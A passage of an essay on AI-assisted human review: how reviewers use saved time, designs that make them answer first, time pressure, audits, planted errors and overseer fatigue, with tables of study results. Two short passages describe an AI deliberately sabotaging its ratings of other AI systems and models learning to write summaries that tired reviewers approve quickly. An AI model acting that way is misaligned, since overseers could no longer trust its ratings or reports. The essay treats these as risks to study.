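None of these methods determines what happens to the time that AI saves. Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes for 100 outputs, 10 of which are defective. Without help, she needs an average of 5 minutes to find a defect (κ = 5), so she catches 45% of the defects by spending three minutes on each output. With AI, κ falls to 3.33, and she catches the same share in two minutes per output. These numbers are assumed, and the detection formula comes from Lijo's model.

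| What she does | Minutes per output | Total minutes | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 3 | 300 | 5.5 of 10 |
| Uses AI and finishes early | 2 | 200 | 5.5 of 10 |
| Uses AI and spends the spare time on the same outputs | 3 | 300 | 4.1 of 10 |
| Uses AI and takes 50 more outputs | 2 | 300 | 8.2 of 15 |

If an escaped defect causes ten hours of later work and a repair takes ten minutes, as in the earlier example, a reviewer would do better to spend the spare 100 minutes on the same outputs than to finish early, because this saves about 840 minutes of later work.

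Whether the reviewer should take on more outputs is harder to judge. More defects escape in total, but the rate per output is the same as before. If people would use the other 50 outputs anyway and nobody else would review them, all five of their defects would escape. Closer scrutiny of the first 100 would then leave 9.1 defects across all 150, compared with 8.2 if the reviewer spread her time evenly. Closer scrutiny of the first 100 is better only if the extra outputs can wait or someone else can check them.

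The example also assumes that AI makes every defect easier to find. If a defect the AI did not flag still takes five minutes to find on average, cutting the review time per output from three minutes to two lowers the chance of catching it from 45% to 33%. The reviewer would probably not notice the drop, because she would still be finding plenty of flagged defects.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

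One way to protect a reviewer's own judgement is to make her commit to an answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs meant to make people think before following an AI. In one, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

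The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Three designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The designs reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but didn't remove it. With them, people adopted the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. For the complete decision, including the replacement, the difference was smaller (26% versus 30%) and could be due to chance.

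Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost almost as much accuracy on the questions the AI got right as they gained on the ones it got wrong. The averages imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

People also tended to dislike and distrust the designs under which they performed best when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy mentally demanding tasks benefited more than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

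### Working against the clock

Answering first takes time, which matters most to reviewers who have little of it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 316 people spend 20 minutes on logic puzzles that involved choosing medicines for sick aliens. Half saw countdown timers, including one that recommended spending at most 60 seconds on each puzzle. People scored a full point for the best medicine and half a point for one that worked less well. The AI alone scored 70%.

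| | Score, no timer | Seconds, no timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| AI's answer first | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Over-reliance here is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people adopted, including any they would have chosen themselves.

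Without a timer, it made no significant difference whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. With a timer, people who answered first took 14 seconds longer on each puzzle and over-relied on the AI less, but scored about the same per puzzle. At these speeds, they would finish 22 puzzles in 20 minutes and score 17 points, while people who saw the AI's answer first would finish about 29 and score 22.

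Delaying the AI's answer may be worthwhile for some people. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they over-relied on the AI, a tendency that stayed fairly stable over the session. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half who over-relied more scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the AI's answer first. The other half gained nothing from the delay. A system could delay the answer only for people who over-rely more, but this analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not test such a system.

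An earlier experiment with 159 people suggests that habits formed under time pressure can persist. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and once they had worked with a timer, they stayed fast without one. If reviewers behave the same way, an employer that relaxes its targets may not immediately get closer scrutiny.

### Early or late access to AI

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) at the University of Chicago varied how much time 393 people had for a task and when they could use AI. Participants imagined they were on a city council deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the water supply. They read up to seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining their decision.

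Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use GPT-4o throughout, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some not at all. Their essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors.

| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the first third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
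| AI throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| AI in the last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| No AI | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people who had AI from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. Many in the late group said they could not make good use of it so late. With 30 minutes, the late group did better than the early group, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. There is strong evidence that the effect of access depends on the time available, but the evidence that early access makes essays worse when people have plenty of time is weaker than the abstract's word "impaired" suggests.

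How people used the longer time is more relevant to the question of reinvestment. Compared with the 10-minute groups, people without AI made 2.1 more arguments that had not appeared in any AI response, and those with late access made 1.8 more. The increase was only 0.07 for people with AI throughout and 0.28 for those with early access. The early and late groups both had 20 minutes to work alone, the early group after using AI and the late group before, which suggests that the order mattered more than the amount of time alone.

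Some of this gap is automatic, as with comments in code review, because an argument the AI has already made can't count as the person's own. But with 30 minutes, people who had AI throughout also remembered less of the documents than people without it, and they correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44%.

When given 30 minutes, people who got AI access at the end wrote less one-sided essays than people without AI, and made about as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the settlement at first, then added about two arguments in favour that also appeared in the AI's answers. For reviewers with enough time, these results support forming a view first and then using AI to challenge it.

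Writing an essay is different from looking for errors, and these participants were new to the task. According to Fu's account for the university, Zhi next wants to study how recruiters use AI in hiring decisions, which are closer to ordinary reviewing.

### Evidence without verdicts and limited caseloads

Reviewers also have to reach their own conclusion when the AI shows them evidence but no verdict. In Google DeepMind's experiment, showing only evidence helped new raters without making them over-rely on the AI, but it took longer than working alone and stopped helping once they had more practice.

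An employer can protect time more directly by setting a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases. In the time budget above, a three-minute minimum would add 100 minutes compared with finishing early, a 50% increase in reviewing time. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had more time followed the AI's recommendation less closely and drew more on their own knowledge. But a reviewer can keep a case open for the minimum time without examining it. The DeepMind raters slowed down when a bonus depended on accuracy, but those with AI help did not become more accurate.

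Reviewing fewer cases might also make the work more bearable. The people who oversaw AI grading for Faas and colleagues disliked checking every answer. They preferred to look for points the AI had awarded wrongly, or to make sure borderline cases were graded fairly. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), researchers followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI system for three months. The researchers expect the number of required weekly reviews to affect how tolerable the work is, but they did not vary that number.

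### Audits of work that nobody flagged

Reviewers and AI can miss the same error, and routing leaves many items that no person sees. An organisation can estimate how many errors remain by having people check a random sample. In the DeepMind study, a random sample of 100 sentences that the AI decided alone would contain about eight errors.

Finding these errors requires better reviewers than the original ones. Suppose the auditor judges 80% of sentences correctly, whether the AI was right or wrong. She would find about six of the eight errors but also reject about 18 correct sentences, so she would estimate the AI's error rate at three times its true value. Trained fact-checkers would probably do better, but they cost much more per sentence. Later events sometimes reveal some of the errors, as interval cancers did in the MASAI trial, but this can take years.

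Audits also don't make reviewers look more closely while they are reviewing a case. An organisation can learn from audits whether its reviewers need more time, better tools or fewer cases, but this helps only if it acts on the results.

### Planted errors

An organisation can measure reviewers' attention more directly by planting known errors among the real work and counting how many they catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests doing this for people who oversee AI agents. If someone misses planted errors, the employer could give them a break, different work or more training.

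A test of whether reviewers are paying attention needs errors that they find only by looking for them. According to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who oversee AI agents often decide whether to check further based on whether the result appears to work. An obvious failure can "snap" them back to attention, so it can't show whether they were paying attention before. The researchers therefore also used silent failures, which nobody notices without checking.

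Asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor substitute for examining what they checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of ones that could reveal the particular fault.

Planted errors give only a rough measure of a reviewer's detection rate unless there are many of them. If she catches 5 out of 10, her true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If she catches 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, but at three minutes each, those 100 items take five hours. Measuring a whole team is more practical than judging one person.

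Planting errors has other drawbacks. Someone has to invent realistic errors and make sure none reaches a patient or a customer. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the results will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted ones. But people tend to miss rare targets, so planted errors might help reviewers stay alert by making errors more common.

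Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate performance. A drop in review time is also ambiguous, because reviewers should speed up if the AI has improved. Planted errors avoid this problem, since missing one is a mistake however good the AI is.

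### When less human deliberation is right

If the AI judges better than the person, more human thinking can make the result worse. In the meal experiment, people would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time if they had always copied the AI. They picked it 57% of the time with the designs that made them think and 56% of the time without those designs. A hospital or platform that cares only about average accuracy might reasonably let such an AI decide alone.

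More elaborate oversight methods can also fail to beat a simple conversation with a good model. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges did better than letting people freely consult a leading model. Carro and colleagues later found that debate helped people but a single AI adviser did not. Their result is not a counterexample, because the adviser had to defend an assigned answer whether or not it was right.

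Experiments with AI judges support the case for less human involvement. GPT-5.2 chose the right answer 84.8% of the time before reading a debate and 90.4% afterwards, while people reached only 57.6% after reading one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people because about half of them started with a false belief, but a gap this large makes it hard to justify human judges on accuracy alone. Debate did not always help AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance.

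Jain and colleagues give other reasons to keep people involved. AI can be much better than people overall and still do unexpectedly badly on certain problems. People are also the authority on what they want. And a capable AI might deliberately sabotage the ratings it gives to other AI systems, in which case its accuracy on ordinary test questions would be weak evidence that it can be trusted.

These are reasons to focus human attention where it improves decisions, rather than to slow down every decision. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, people who rarely over-relied on the AI scored higher than either the AI alone or people without AI, while those who often over-relied did not clearly beat both. Designers may have to choose between giving the second group more support and involving them less.

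### Whether overseeing AI wears people out

The measures so far rely on people being able to scrutinise AI well if they have the time and a reason to. Mitchell and colleagues dispute that people can do this in a position paper published in August 2026, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who only supervise gradually lose the skills and awareness they need to step in. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as the system becomes more capable.

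Mitchell and colleagues say AI agents make the problem worse because they produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Agents also keep asking for permission, and people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. These interruptions can be frequent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

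The decline in checking could reinforce itself. Suppose a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains the next model on them, that model will learn to write summaries that people approve quickly, and reviewers will check even less.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the work continues. They answer the suggestion that better explanations will solve the problem by saying that tired people don't read explanations closely and that explanations can mislead. They also reject the argument that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, partly because developers train models on human ratings, which become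 less reliable as raters pay less attention.

Their paper makes a plausible case that long hours of approving AI actions harm attention, but it does not measure this. Much of its evidence consists of self-reports or studies in which people used AI to do a task rather than to review one. Some evidence points the other way, since the DeepMind raters seem to have become more accurate at rating without help as they practised. However, rating sentences for an hour or two is unlike supervising an agent all day. Those raters also had to research each claim and reach their own verdict, which probably exercises skills that clicking "approve" does not.

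Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI for this reason, along with breaks, rotation between tasks, and separating the people who approve AI output from those who benefit from its approval. They have not tested these proposals. Breaks, audits and planted errors do have an advantage over asking reviewers to be more careful, because they still work when a reviewer is too tired to notice that her attention has slipped.
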